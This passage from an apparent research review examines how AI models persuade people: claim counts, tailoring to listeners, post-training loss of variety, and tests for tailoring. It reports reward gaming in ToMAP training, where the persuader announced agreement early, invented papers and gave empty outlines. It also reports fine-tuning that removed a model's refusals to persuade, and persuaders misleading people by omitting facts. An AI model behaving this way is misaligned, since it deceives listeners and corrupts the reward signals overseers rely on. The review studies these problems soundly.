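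The changes in listeners' ratings fit the claim-density explanation. Ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and better than the number of words did.

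However, the debaters made far fewer claims than even the restricted AI. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, bringing the total to between four and five. They were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have relied on something else as well.

Each additional claim also seems to persuade people less than the one before. At 0.30 points per claim, the AI should have lost 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and listeners, but diminishing returns would not be surprising.

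MindGames found no evidence that saying more persuades people more. After Moore and colleagues controlled for who the persuader was and whether the listener's values were visible, the number of disclosures did not predict success in either experiment. In Experiment 2, longer messages were associated with less success. But MindGames counts only nine facts as disclosures, so the measure misses much of what o3 told people. For example, o3's figure for food waste would count as a claim in the other studies but does not count as a disclosure here.

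Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same persuasion prompt as the *Levers* study and some of the same issues, and found in 2026 that a newer model made about 2.9 times as many claims per message as the *Levers* average. The difference in models is the obvious explanation, but this was not a controlled comparison.

### Facts that fit the listener

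A persuader who states many facts can still choose them to suit the listener. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examines conversations in which a model tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Each participant first describes the theory and the evidence that convinces them, and the model then responds to that evidence.

The researchers changed one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants' belief still fell by about as much when the model told them in advance that it wanted to change their minds, or presented the exchange as a debate. Halving the length of its replies or replacing the conversation with a single tailored message also made little difference. Only telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning substantially weakened the effect.

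So facts were necessary in this setting, but large amounts of text were not. The restricted AI in the debaters' experiment had its word count cut by more than four-fifths and had to wait before each reply, which is a much harsher limit than half-length answers. The believers had also told the model their reasons, and a few facts that answer someone's own reasons might persuade as well as many that don't. Costello and colleagues did not include a group that received equally good facts chosen without regard to those reasons, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the tailoring contributed.

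Accuracy seems to matter less. In the *Levers* study, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. Telling Llama 3.1 to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims and not what persuaded people. In the later study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners' suspicion that the other side had lied was almost uncorrelated with how many of its claims were false (r = 0.05).

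### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give three possible explanations, which their data can't tell apart:

- Each claim may persuade the listener a little more.
- A longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that this particular listener finds convincing.
- The listener may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them.

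These explanations have different consequences for tailoring. If claims add up, a tailored claim should persuade more than a random one, and a persuader would want to make as many tailored claims as possible. If a long list works because it includes the right argument, it is a substitute for knowing the listener. If the length of the list impresses people rather than its contents, tailoring the contents will add very little.

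In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked listeners to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5 instead of only before and after the conversation. Of the 84 listeners, 44 hardly changed their ratings. The other 40 shifted a lot, mostly near the beginning, and then moved part of the way back.

That early jump does not look like small effects adding up steadily. It would make sense if some people quickly heard an argument that worked for them and others never did. But a strong first impression would produce the same jump, and the statistical method sorts people into groups whether or not two distinct kinds of listener exist.

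### A worked example

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose people commonly give 12 arguments for eating less meat, and exactly one of them would persuade Dilip. A persuader who knows nothing about him and gives one argument at random has a 1 in 12 chance of success, or 8%. Giving eight different arguments raises the chance to 8 in 12, or 67%.

Now suppose another persuader studies Dilip, chooses one argument for him and is right 60% of the time. That is impressive for a judge of character, but reciting eight of the 12 arguments on the list would succeed more often, 67% of the time. Reciting seven would fall just short, at 58%.

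The tailored persuader can also make more than one argument. If it starts with its best guess and then adds seven others at random, the first argument succeeds 60% of the time and the others succeed in 7/11 of the remaining cases, for a total of 85%. With only two arguments, it would succeed 64% of the time, compared with 17% for a persuader who chose both at random. Tailoring therefore helps most when a conversation is short, and it matters less for a model that can write 300 words in a second.

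All this assumes that the wrong arguments do no harm. Suppose instead that one of the 11 would put Dilip off so badly that nothing else could persuade him. A persuader who gives *k* random arguments now has to include the good one and leave out the bad one:

$$P = \frac{k}{12} \times \frac{12-k}{11}$$

The first fraction is the chance that the list includes the good argument. The second is the chance that it then leaves out the harmful one.

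| Random arguments given | Success if none does harm | Success if one does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 33% | 24% |
| 6 | 50% | 27% |
| 8 | 67% | 24% |
| 12 | 100% | 0% |

A long list of arguments no longer works as well as a single argument that is right 60% of the time. A random persuader succeeds at most 27% of the time, and its success rate falls the more arguments it adds. MindGames penalizes extra statements even more, which is why o3's habit of stating many facts failed against the bot.

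Real conversations probably fall in between. Ruth would not like being told to replace beef with chicken for the sake of the climate, but she could ignore the advice and keep listening. The positive link between claims and persuasion in the large studies suggests that on ordinary political issues, an argument that doesn't appeal to the listener usually does little harm.

### Human persuaders do much the same

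People also tailor their arguments less than one might expect. In hidden games, human persuaders made about six appeals to the bot but fewer than two to human listeners, and the facts they chose for those listeners would rarely have persuaded the bot. Other people had won 29% of hidden games against the bot, so the ability to tailor is fairly common. Moore and colleagues suggest that people avoid working out what someone else thinks when they don't need to, because it takes effort.

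Some of the human persuaders' arguments were clearly stock ones. In an Experiment 2 game about the development of language models, the listener objected that a proposal would reduce safety. The persuader replied that the economy was slowing down and safety errors could be fixed later. In Experiment 3, a persuader told a different listener that safety could be improved later. Both listeners agreed. Another persuader tailored the argument better. After learning that the listener wanted the public to trust language models, this persuader argued that regulation now was the way to earn that trust.

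Liberals and conservatives often have trouble arguing from each other's values. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and promised to enter the most persuasive writers in a draw for $50. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty or respect for authority. Most (74%) appealed to liberal values such as fairness, and 34% contradicted conservative values, for example by telling readers that their religion should have no place in the law.

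The fairly strict coding rule can't explain the difference, because it also applied to liberal values. An argument counted as fitting a set of values only if at least three of four coders agreed, or a fifth coder broke a tie. These writers gave the reasons that had presumably convinced them.

Feinberg and Willer also found that arguments rewritten to suit the other side's values were typically more persuasive. The moral reframing prompt did badly in the *Levers* study, but the models in that study had to come up with such arguments during a conversation, whereas Feinberg and Willer wrote theirs in advance.

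Attention to the listener also did not help the human persuaders whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited. In 71% of their conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the ones who turned to stories may have been those who knew few facts about the issue.

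The same study also tested persuasion with real money. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude was instructed to use the same strategy with every listener, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did. Claude could still have adapted those facts as it went along, but it did not need a different strategy for each donor.

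### One argument for everybody

A stock argument would work especially well if people responded to it in much the same way. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that they mostly do, at least when the argument contains political information. Supporters of opposing parties start from different opinions, but the same information moves both groups in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. In his earlier dissertation, Coppock (2016) looked for exceptions in 20 experiments. He divided people by demographic group, previous opinions and combinations of the two, and found no group that moved away from the information it received. In most cases the changes in opinion lasted at least ten days.

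These findings support the first explanation for GPT-4's null result, that microtargeting through text is a weak strategy, at least when it relies on details such as age and party.

Coppock's results are evidence against tailoring by group, but they leave open how much a persuader could gain by learning what a particular person cares about. Individuals can differ even when groups respond alike. Suppose an argument about health persuades one person in ten on the left and one in ten on the right. The two groups move in parallel, yet nine people in ten on each side needed to hear something else. Every member of both groups could be like Dilip in the worked example, and the one good argument for each person could have nothing to do with party.

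### Careful and casual listeners

How much tailoring matters may also depend on how hard the listener is thinking. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes two routes to persuasion. People on the central route think carefully about the arguments, while people on the peripheral route rely on cues that take little effort to notice, such as who is speaking. Moore and colleagues describe the peripheral route as people's default, because it is less work.

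In an experiment reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) gave students a magazine advertisement that contained either strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary people. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who had a reason to care about the product, while the celebrities had more effect on those who didn't.

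The number of arguments can also be a peripheral cue. *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be relying on simple rules of thumb agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. Someone who judges a case this way will be impressed by 37 claims whether or not any of them fits.

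People who talk to a model may not be listening so casually. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* combines eight experiments with 6,139 people and finds that human persuaders were not meaningfully more persuasive with listeners of their own age, gender or race. This would be expected if conversation makes people think, since a shared background is a peripheral cue. But a model, unlike a human persuader, can send 300 words at a time, and long, rapid messages may give listeners less chance to think of objections.

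Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured the effects again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, which counts against the idea that it persuaded listeners more superficially. But the comparison is imprecise because so little of either effect remained.

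Moore and colleagues predict that tailoring matters more with reflective listeners, and that people may therefore persuade them better than o3 does. If Dilip thinks about each argument, he will notice that heart disease and cattle emissions have nothing to do with his evenings, and a long list of such points will not impress him. No one has yet checked this prediction by testing the same persuaders on both careful and casual listeners. In the closest evidence, the AI led human persuaders by 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. This small difference fits the prediction, but knowing about an issue is not the same as thinking hard about it, and the AI was ahead in both groups.

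## Why do models fall back on stock arguments, and can that be changed?

Models may rely on stock arguments because of the text they learn from, the preferences that later shape their answers, or the prompts people write. Stock arguments also persuade people well enough, but that alone doesn't explain why models use them. Much of the evidence comes from jokes, stories and poems, so applying it to arguments takes some inference.

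### Common arguments in the training text

People who write about eating less meat probably mention health far more often than how a chickpea dinner can be ready in half an hour. A model that learns from their writing should therefore give the health argument more readily than the one about quick dinners.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each name occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. But when asked for a single state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

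So how often arguments appear in the training text can explain which ones a model favours, but not why it gives so few others. A model that reproduced those frequencies would mention heart health to many listeners, the climate to some and chickpeas to a few.

Stock material can also come from the much smaller collections of examples that developers use in post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring use of the name Elias and a lighthouse in one open model's fiction to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Researchers could try to trace a stock argument in the same way, at least for models whose training data are public.

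### What post-training does to variety

Most of the narrowing seems to happen after a model has learned to predict text. Zhang and colleagues measured it in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. They asked each version to continue poems and scored how different its answers were, with 100% meaning completely dissimilar. The original model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 10.8% after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

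In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of another open model, Olmo 3, across 15 tasks. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned from examples written by two other models, while the "Instruct" version learned from a wider range of sources. "RL-Zero" skipped the first two training stages and had only reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

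| Version | Change after fine-tuning | Change after preference training | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

The training examples therefore seem to affect when variety disappears, though both full versions ended up with similar levels of variety. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. Depending on the model and the data, it can raise or lower variety toward a target.

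A model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less varied. The Think model's stories scored 0.80 for varied wording, up from 0.23 for the original model, but 0.20 for varied meaning, down from 0.54. Someone who asks such a model the same question twice may get quite different sentences with much the same content, so a stock argument can look new.

The Think model lost 78% of the original variety on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. PRISM is the closest of the 15 tasks to public debate, but Karouzos and colleagues say their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared. Some of the remaining answers still contradicted one another, which could mean either that the model gave several points of view or that it was inconsistent.

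Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one programming test, more than 90% of the drop in variety came from the model making fewer errors. RL-Zero kept its variety but remained much less accurate at mathematics. An argument about meat can't be checked against a correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether post-training has removed bad arguments or just unusual ones.

### A preference for familiar text

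Preference training depends on people judging which answers are better, and those people may like what is familiar. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They connect it with psychological findings that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

To look for this bias, they used HelpSteer, a collection of model answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then calculated how likely two models without post-training were to produce each answer. People tended to rate the more likely answer as more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, where zero would mean no bias.

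Even a small bias can narrow a model's answers considerably. Suppose the score an answer receives is its real quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability. A standard form of preference training also has a setting, β, for how strongly it holds the model to its original behaviour. If several answers are equally good, the best-scoring model gives each of them with a probability proportional to:

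$$p^{\gamma}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here *p* is the answer's original probability. With no bias, γ is 1 and the probabilities don't change. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common.

The next table applies this to four equally good arguments for eating less meat. The starting percentages are invented.

| Argument | Original share | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
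|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| Climate | 30% | 27% | 19% |
| Animal welfare | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Quick to cook | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The argument that would suit Dilip drops from one in ten answers to about one in a thousand, although nobody judged it worse.

HelpSteer gives reasonable evidence that the bias exists, but answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways, and the more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text chosen for being improbable is often defective, so some of the preference for likely text may be a preference for text that makes sense. HelpSteer also isn't a collection of debates, so α might be different for arguments.

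### Do evaluators reward common arguments?

To test arguments directly, Kim and colleagues took 102 of their New York Times debates and compared essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays with essays whose main argument was unique. They made this comparison separately for human essays and for essays models wrote when asked for variety. Six automatic evaluators scored the essays: two reward models trained on human preferences, Skywork-V2 and ArmoRM; two standard methods for using a language model as a judge, MT-Bench and WildBench; a judge of argument quality; and a reward model for creative writing.

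| Evaluator | Debates favouring shared arguments, human essays | Debates favouring shared arguments, model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| MT-Bench | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| WildBench | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Creative writing | 59.3% | 61.8% |

All six favoured shared arguments, and every result was statistically significant except the creative-writing result for human essays. The preference remained when the evaluators saw only the main argument, so how the essays were written doesn't fully explain it.

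Kim and colleagues describe this as a potential incentive, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. If a developer used one of these evaluators to score a model's answers during post-training, common arguments would tend to earn higher scores. But the researchers scored existing essays. They didn't train a model with any of the evaluators or show that the makers of the five models used evaluators with the same preference. To establish a cause, someone would have to train copies of one model with evaluators that differ only in how much they favour common arguments, then compare what the copies write.

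The preference for common arguments may also be partly justified. Some arguments are common because they are good, and the judge of argument quality also favoured common ones. An evaluator that scored only quality might therefore reward common arguments without any bias towards familiarity.

The results were more lopsided when the researchers paired 550 human and model essays that made the same main argument, across 140 debates. Both general reward models favoured the model's essay in every debate, while the creative-writing evaluator had no clear preference. This suggests that most of these evaluators also reward the way models develop an argument, perhaps including the general, hedged reasons that Kim and colleagues found in model essays.

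*Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that model judges that seem to prefer their own writing are favoring text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Its main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge.

### Training a model to persuade

Moore and colleagues suggested that o3 had learned to associate long, informative answers with reward. This has some support, since model judges are known to prefer longer answers. Training a model specifically to persuade could have a similar effect, because conversations with more factual claims tend to shift opinion further. A model rewarded for those shifts might learn to add claims instead of learning about the listener.

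Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, show how persuasion training can leave the listener out. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 in stages and tested its texts on 835 Americans. The first stage used conspiracy websites to stop the model from refusing requests to persuade. The second used persuasive arguments, each paired with the claim it supported, and increased the average change of opinion by 73%, though the effect was still fairly small (d = 0.30, or 0.3 standard deviations). The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim, labelled to show which had shifted opinion more, and produced no detectable improvement.

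None of those training examples described a reader, so the model could learn what tends to persuade people but not how to choose an argument for a particular person. In the test, it received each participant's profile, including a value that mattered to them, described in their own words. GPT-4 received the same profiles, and its texts did no better than neutral ones. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't count claims or compare the arguments written for different readers, so their results don't show whether the successful training led to more claims or better tailoring.

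### Prompts that leave out the listener

People often ask for an argument without saying who it is for. A stock argument is then a sensible answer, and no change in training could supply the missing details about that person.

But missing information can't be the whole explanation. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 made much the same core argument whether or not it knew the reader's job, religion and party. Some models in the hidden MindGames games asked for information and then failed to use it.

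Prompts can bring back some of the variety that post-training removes. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability attached to each. With this prompt, the preference-trained version of Tulu 3 recovered about two-thirds of the original model's variety, compared with less than a quarter when asked for a single answer. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The unusual answers are evidently still available, but the probabilities reflect how typical each argument is, so they don't help a persuader work out which one would suit Dilip.

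### ToMAP

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained a model to use information about its listener when persuading. The persuader was a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the listener was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to begin by opposing the claim. Training used about 18,200 claims from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

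Two components add information to the persuader's prompt:

- The counterclaim predictor asks the persuader model to list objections the listener might have, three by default. For eating less meat, one might be that vegetarian meals take too long to cook.
- The attitude predictor is a separate, much simpler classifier. It takes the conversation so far and estimates, on a five-point scale, how far the listener agrees with each objection. The researchers built it because just asking a language model for these estimates didn't work well enough.

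The persuader then reasons privately and writes its argument. After the listener replies, the researchers measure its agreement with the claim, *a*, and with the opposite claim, *b*, each from 0 to 4. They use both because models sometimes agree with a statement and its opposite. The combined score is:

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{a-b}{8}$$

A listener that rates "people should eat less meat" at 1 and the opposite at 3 has a score of 0.25. If both ratings move to 2, the score rises to 0.5.

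The main reward is the rise in this score divided by the largest possible rise. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 is a third of the possible 0.75, so the reward is 0.33. A rise from 0.75 to 1 is the largest possible, so the reward is 1. If the score falls, the reward is negative, and its size is the fall divided by the starting score.

Early on, the researchers found that the persuader tended to repeat itself, so they added a repetition penalty. It applies when more than 10% of an argument's eight-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) have appeared in the persuader's earlier turns. At 30% overlap, the penalty is only 0.02, which is small next to a typical gain from persuasion. It also covers only repeated wording within one conversation, so a persuader could move through stock arguments about health, emissions and animal welfare without any penalty.

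Averaged over three collections of topics and three listener models, a small model trained with ToMAP shifted agreement by 17.48 points out of 100. The same model shifted it by 13.84 points with reinforcement learning alone and by 11.76 with neither method. The researchers report a 26.14% gain for ToMAP over reinforcement learning alone. The ToMAP model also did better than GPT-4o (12.54 points) and about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (17.02 points).

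Without training, the small base model could not use information about the listener effectively. Adding the listener's objections and attitudes to its prompt helped very little, and on some topics made it worse at persuading. This may not hold for larger models.

Another of the researchers' tests makes it less clear that ToMAP learned to tailor. They replaced the predicted attitudes with other values and measured the effect on the Qwen listener. These are averages over the three collections of topics:

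| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 12.0 |
| Trained with objections but no attitudes | 11.9 |
| ToMAP with random attitudes | 17.8 |
| ToMAP with predicted attitudes | 19.2 |
| ToMAP with the listener's actual attitudes | 19.1 |

With random attitude scores, ToMAP kept about four-fifths of its advantage over reinforcement learning alone, so most of the benefit did not come from accurate information about the listener. Training with attitude scores in the prompt may have taught the model to address particular objections, whether or not the listener held them. That would improve its arguments without tailoring them to the listener. With a Llama listener, ToMAP did worse than reinforcement learning alone on all three collections of topics.

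The main limitation is that Han and colleagues tested ToMAP only on language models, and tactics that work on a model may not work on people. In early experiments, the persuader raised its reward by announcing agreement too soon, inventing scientific papers and giving outlines with no detail. The researchers reduced these tricks by changing the prompts and rewards, but they don't regard that as a fundamental solution.

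Simulated listeners can also be too easy to persuade. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a charity appeal, a model playing the listener soon offered about $5. When the researchers used their prompt for more varied answers, the model suggested 10 cents and then decided to keep its $2 payment to buy groceries.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) also used reinforcement learning to make a small model more persuasive, and again the listeners were models. Forty-five people read conversations and judged that the listener's changes of mind were generally reasonable. This supports the simulation, but no one tried to persuade the 45 people themselves.

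### Adapting content or manner

Models already adapt to the people they answer in some ways. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B posts from the forum ChangeMyView and asked for replies that would change the poster's mind. They compared these replies with 7,254 human comments that posters had marked as changing their view.

The researchers used classifiers to detect nine kinds of social intent, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or stressing similarity. Human comments that changed someone's mind were more likely than other comments to share knowledge and stress similarity. These comments also tended to match the post in some respects, for example by stressing similarity when the post did.

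The models matched posts in much the same way, and GPT-3.5 did so more strongly than the successful human comments did on support, knowledge and similarity. But nearly all the models' replies also expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective", and they were less likely than successful human comments to convey knowledge or similarity.

This is adaptation of style, and a phrase that appears in nearly every reply isn't adapted at all. Dönmez and Falenska did not test whether the reasons changed, although the posts were well suited to such a test because they explain why people hold their views. All three models are also old now, and more recent ones such as o3 have plenty of facts to draw on.

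In 83 of 100 comparisons, crowd workers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's view than a human comment that had already changed it. However, the workers were guessing what would persuade someone else.

### Tailoring or stereotype

Islam's audit of climate messages shows how models change what they write when they are given only the groups a reader belongs to. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote 1,320 messages promoting either clean energy or fossil fuels to readers described by gender, age group and US region.

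GPT-4o disproportionately used words such as "trailblazer", "adventure" and "patriot" for men, and words such as "comfort", "tradition" and "home" for women. In a smaller set of 48 messages, the odds of warm words such as "kind" and "caring" were three to six times as high for people over 65 as for everyone else.

In a message for one group of older men, Mistral wrote that clean energy would leave them with "cash for fishing trips". This changes the content of the argument and will suit some of them. The prompt didn't mention fishing, so the model was relying on an assumption about what older men like. Another message began "Men aged 45–64, pragmatism values results", which just repeats the categories in the prompt.

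These messages are targeted rather than tailored. They may also be stereotypes, depending partly on how well their assumptions fit the group. Islam did not compare the messages with what their readers cared about or test whether the messages persuaded anyone.

The audit is also a limited test of how models choose arguments. The prompt for each of the 1,320 messages assigned a theme, such as the economy or human health, so the models could vary the wording and details but not the main reason. If the models had chosen the themes themselves, they might have given men and women different reasons, or the same reasons in different words.

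### What better tailoring would bring

Better tailoring would make some explanations more useful. If a model suggested a chickpea curry, Dilip could cook it tonight, whereas a warning about his heart would leave him to work out what to have for dinner. A model that knew why someone believed a false claim could address that reason without going through every common objection.

The same ability could also help a persuader mislead people without lying. In MindGames, a persuader that knows what the listener values can work out which true facts to leave out. Cheng and You train their persuader on this kind of problem, where it gains by choosing which information to reveal.

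Han and colleagues warn that people could use persuasive models to manipulate opinion or spread misinformation. They argue that users should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out. These measures would help, but users still wouldn't know what the model had left out.

The measured benefit of giving models personal information is still small. If models became much better at using it, tailored persuasion would also be harder for other people to check. When a campaign gives everyone the same stock argument, anyone can dispute it. Ruth would object to a campaign telling people to replace beef with chicken, but she can't if only Owen receives that advice.

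## How can tailoring be tested?

A tailored argument depends on the listener, so researchers can test for tailoring by changing the listener while keeping the topic and side the same.

### A formal definition

Call the persuader's message *M*, the listener *L*, the topic *T* and the side *S*. A persuader that uses only stock arguments satisfies this equation:

$$I(M; L \mid T, S) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the message and the listener. It measures how much someone who already knows the topic and the side can learn about the listener from the message. When it is zero, knowing who the listener is doesn't help that person predict what the message says.

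This holds even if the messages differ. A persuader could choose at random between arguments about health, the climate and cost, as long as each argument was as likely to go to Ruth as to Owen or Dilip.

Mutual information is measured in bits. Identifying one of three equally likely listeners takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A persuader that always gives each listener their own argument conveys all 1.58 bits. If it gives the argument about the heart half the time, regardless of who is listening, and the personal argument the other half, it conveys 0.79 bits.

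A score above zero doesn't prove tailoring. A message that starts "Dear Dilip" identifies him, but it may then give the same argument about heart disease that everyone else gets. Defining *M* as the list of arguments in the message instead of its full text helps, because it leaves out names, jokes and tone. A score of zero isn't always a failure of the model, because a model that has been told nothing about a person can't fit its first message to them.

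Researchers can't calculate this quantity directly for real messages because there are too many possible texts, but they can test for its effects.

### Changing the listener

The most direct test is to ask a model for many messages on one topic, changing only the description of the listener. Researchers might describe 20 people with different reasons for eating meat and collect ten messages for each. They would list the sub-arguments in every message and calculate each pair's overlap, the share of sub-arguments that match.

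Even two messages for the same listener will differ, because a model's output is partly random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average overlap in arguments is 0.70 when the listener is the same and 0.66 when the listeners are different. Changing the listener then accounts for only 4 percentage points of the difference, because 30% of the arguments would have changed anyway. Someone who saw only the second figure might attribute the full 34% to tailoring.

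A permutation test can check whether a gap of 0.04 is larger than chance would be likely to produce. If the listener makes no difference, it doesn't matter which listener's name is attached to which message. A computer shuffles the names among the messages and recalculates the gap, doing this 9,999 times in total. If 120 of the shuffles produce a gap of 0.04 or more, the p-value is (120 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or about 0.012. The 1 added to each number counts the real arrangement. The computer has to shuffle the names among whole messages rather than shuffle the overlap scores, because each message contributes to many scores.

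The test needs enough messages. Six messages, three for each of two listeners, can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Twenty messages can be split in 92,378 ways. With hundreds of messages, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, so its size matters more than its p-value.

Even an irrelevant change to a prompt can alter what a model writes. Rewording Dilip's description might affect the arguments as much as replacing him with Owen. The repeated messages for each listener should therefore come from several wordings of the same description.

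A model may also write differently for different groups because its instructions mention groups. Pauli and colleagues told their models to act as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", and the models wrote about careers for brothers and quality time for sisters.

The choice of listeners matters too. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, created 1,000 fictional people, five for each of 200 topics, whose views come from different experiences. In the paper's example, two people both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. The offer of a better tent might persuade the first person but wouldn't address the second person's complaint. A persuader that responds only to their stated views would give both the same argument.

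Pairs like this would make the overlap test much more demanding than comparing a young woman in a city with an old man in the countryside. Zhuang and colleagues mainly measure how often a persuader succeeds, but researchers could use the same characters to measure how much its arguments change.

### Guessing the listener

In another test, judges read a message with descriptions of four possible listeners and guess which one it was for. The researchers first remove from it names and explicit references such as "as someone who keeps hens".

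A judge who guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. The probability of matching at least 40 out of 100 messages correctly by luck is less than one in a thousand. Each listener should receive the same number of messages. If a model gives everyone the climate argument, the judge might choose Owen every time, but would still be right only 25% of the time.

The judge's success also sets a minimum for the mutual information. If the judge is wrong a proportion *e* of the time, then:

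$$I \geq 2 - H(e) - e \log_2 3$$

Here 2 is the number of bits needed to identify one of four listeners, and *H*(*e*) is the uncertainty about whether the judge is right, which equals −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). If a judge is right 40% of the time, the messages carry at least 0.08 bits about the listener. If a judge is right 70% of the time, they carry at least 0.64 bits. If a judge does no better than chance, the messages may still carry information about the listener that the judge missed.

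Judges can also pick the right listener by guessing from demographics rather than views. Given Mistral's promise of "cash for fishing trips", from Islam's audit of climate messages, most people would pick an older man whether or not he fishes. If the four listeners have the same age, gender, job and region, judges have only the listeners' views to go on.

Removing explicit references is especially important when the judge is a model. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had five models answer requests with and without relevant facts about the user. Three people and the same five models then rated their preference between the answers on a five-point scale. Several of the models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact outright, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated these answers 0.39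 points lower. Such mentions changed the human raters' average by only 0.03 points.

The models that mentioned personal facts most often in their own answers also gave the most credit for such facts when judging. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is a good reason not to let a model judge its own tailoring.

### Swapping the messages

Judges can say who a message seems to be for, but not whether it works better on that person. Researchers can test that by showing each message to the person it was written for and to someone else.

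The table gives two invented examples, with the shift in each listener's agreement in points.

| Message | Ruth, example A | Owen, example A | Ruth, example B | Owen, example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for Ruth | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Written for Owen | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

In example A, the messages shift agreement by an average of 7.5 points when each person gets the message written for them and 5.5 when the messages are swapped, so swapping reduces the average shift by 2 points. In example B, both averages are 6.5. Ruth's message shifts agreement by 3 points more than Owen's for both of them, so it is a stronger message overall rather than one better suited to Ruth. If a study tested only Ruth, that 3-point difference would look like successful tailoring.

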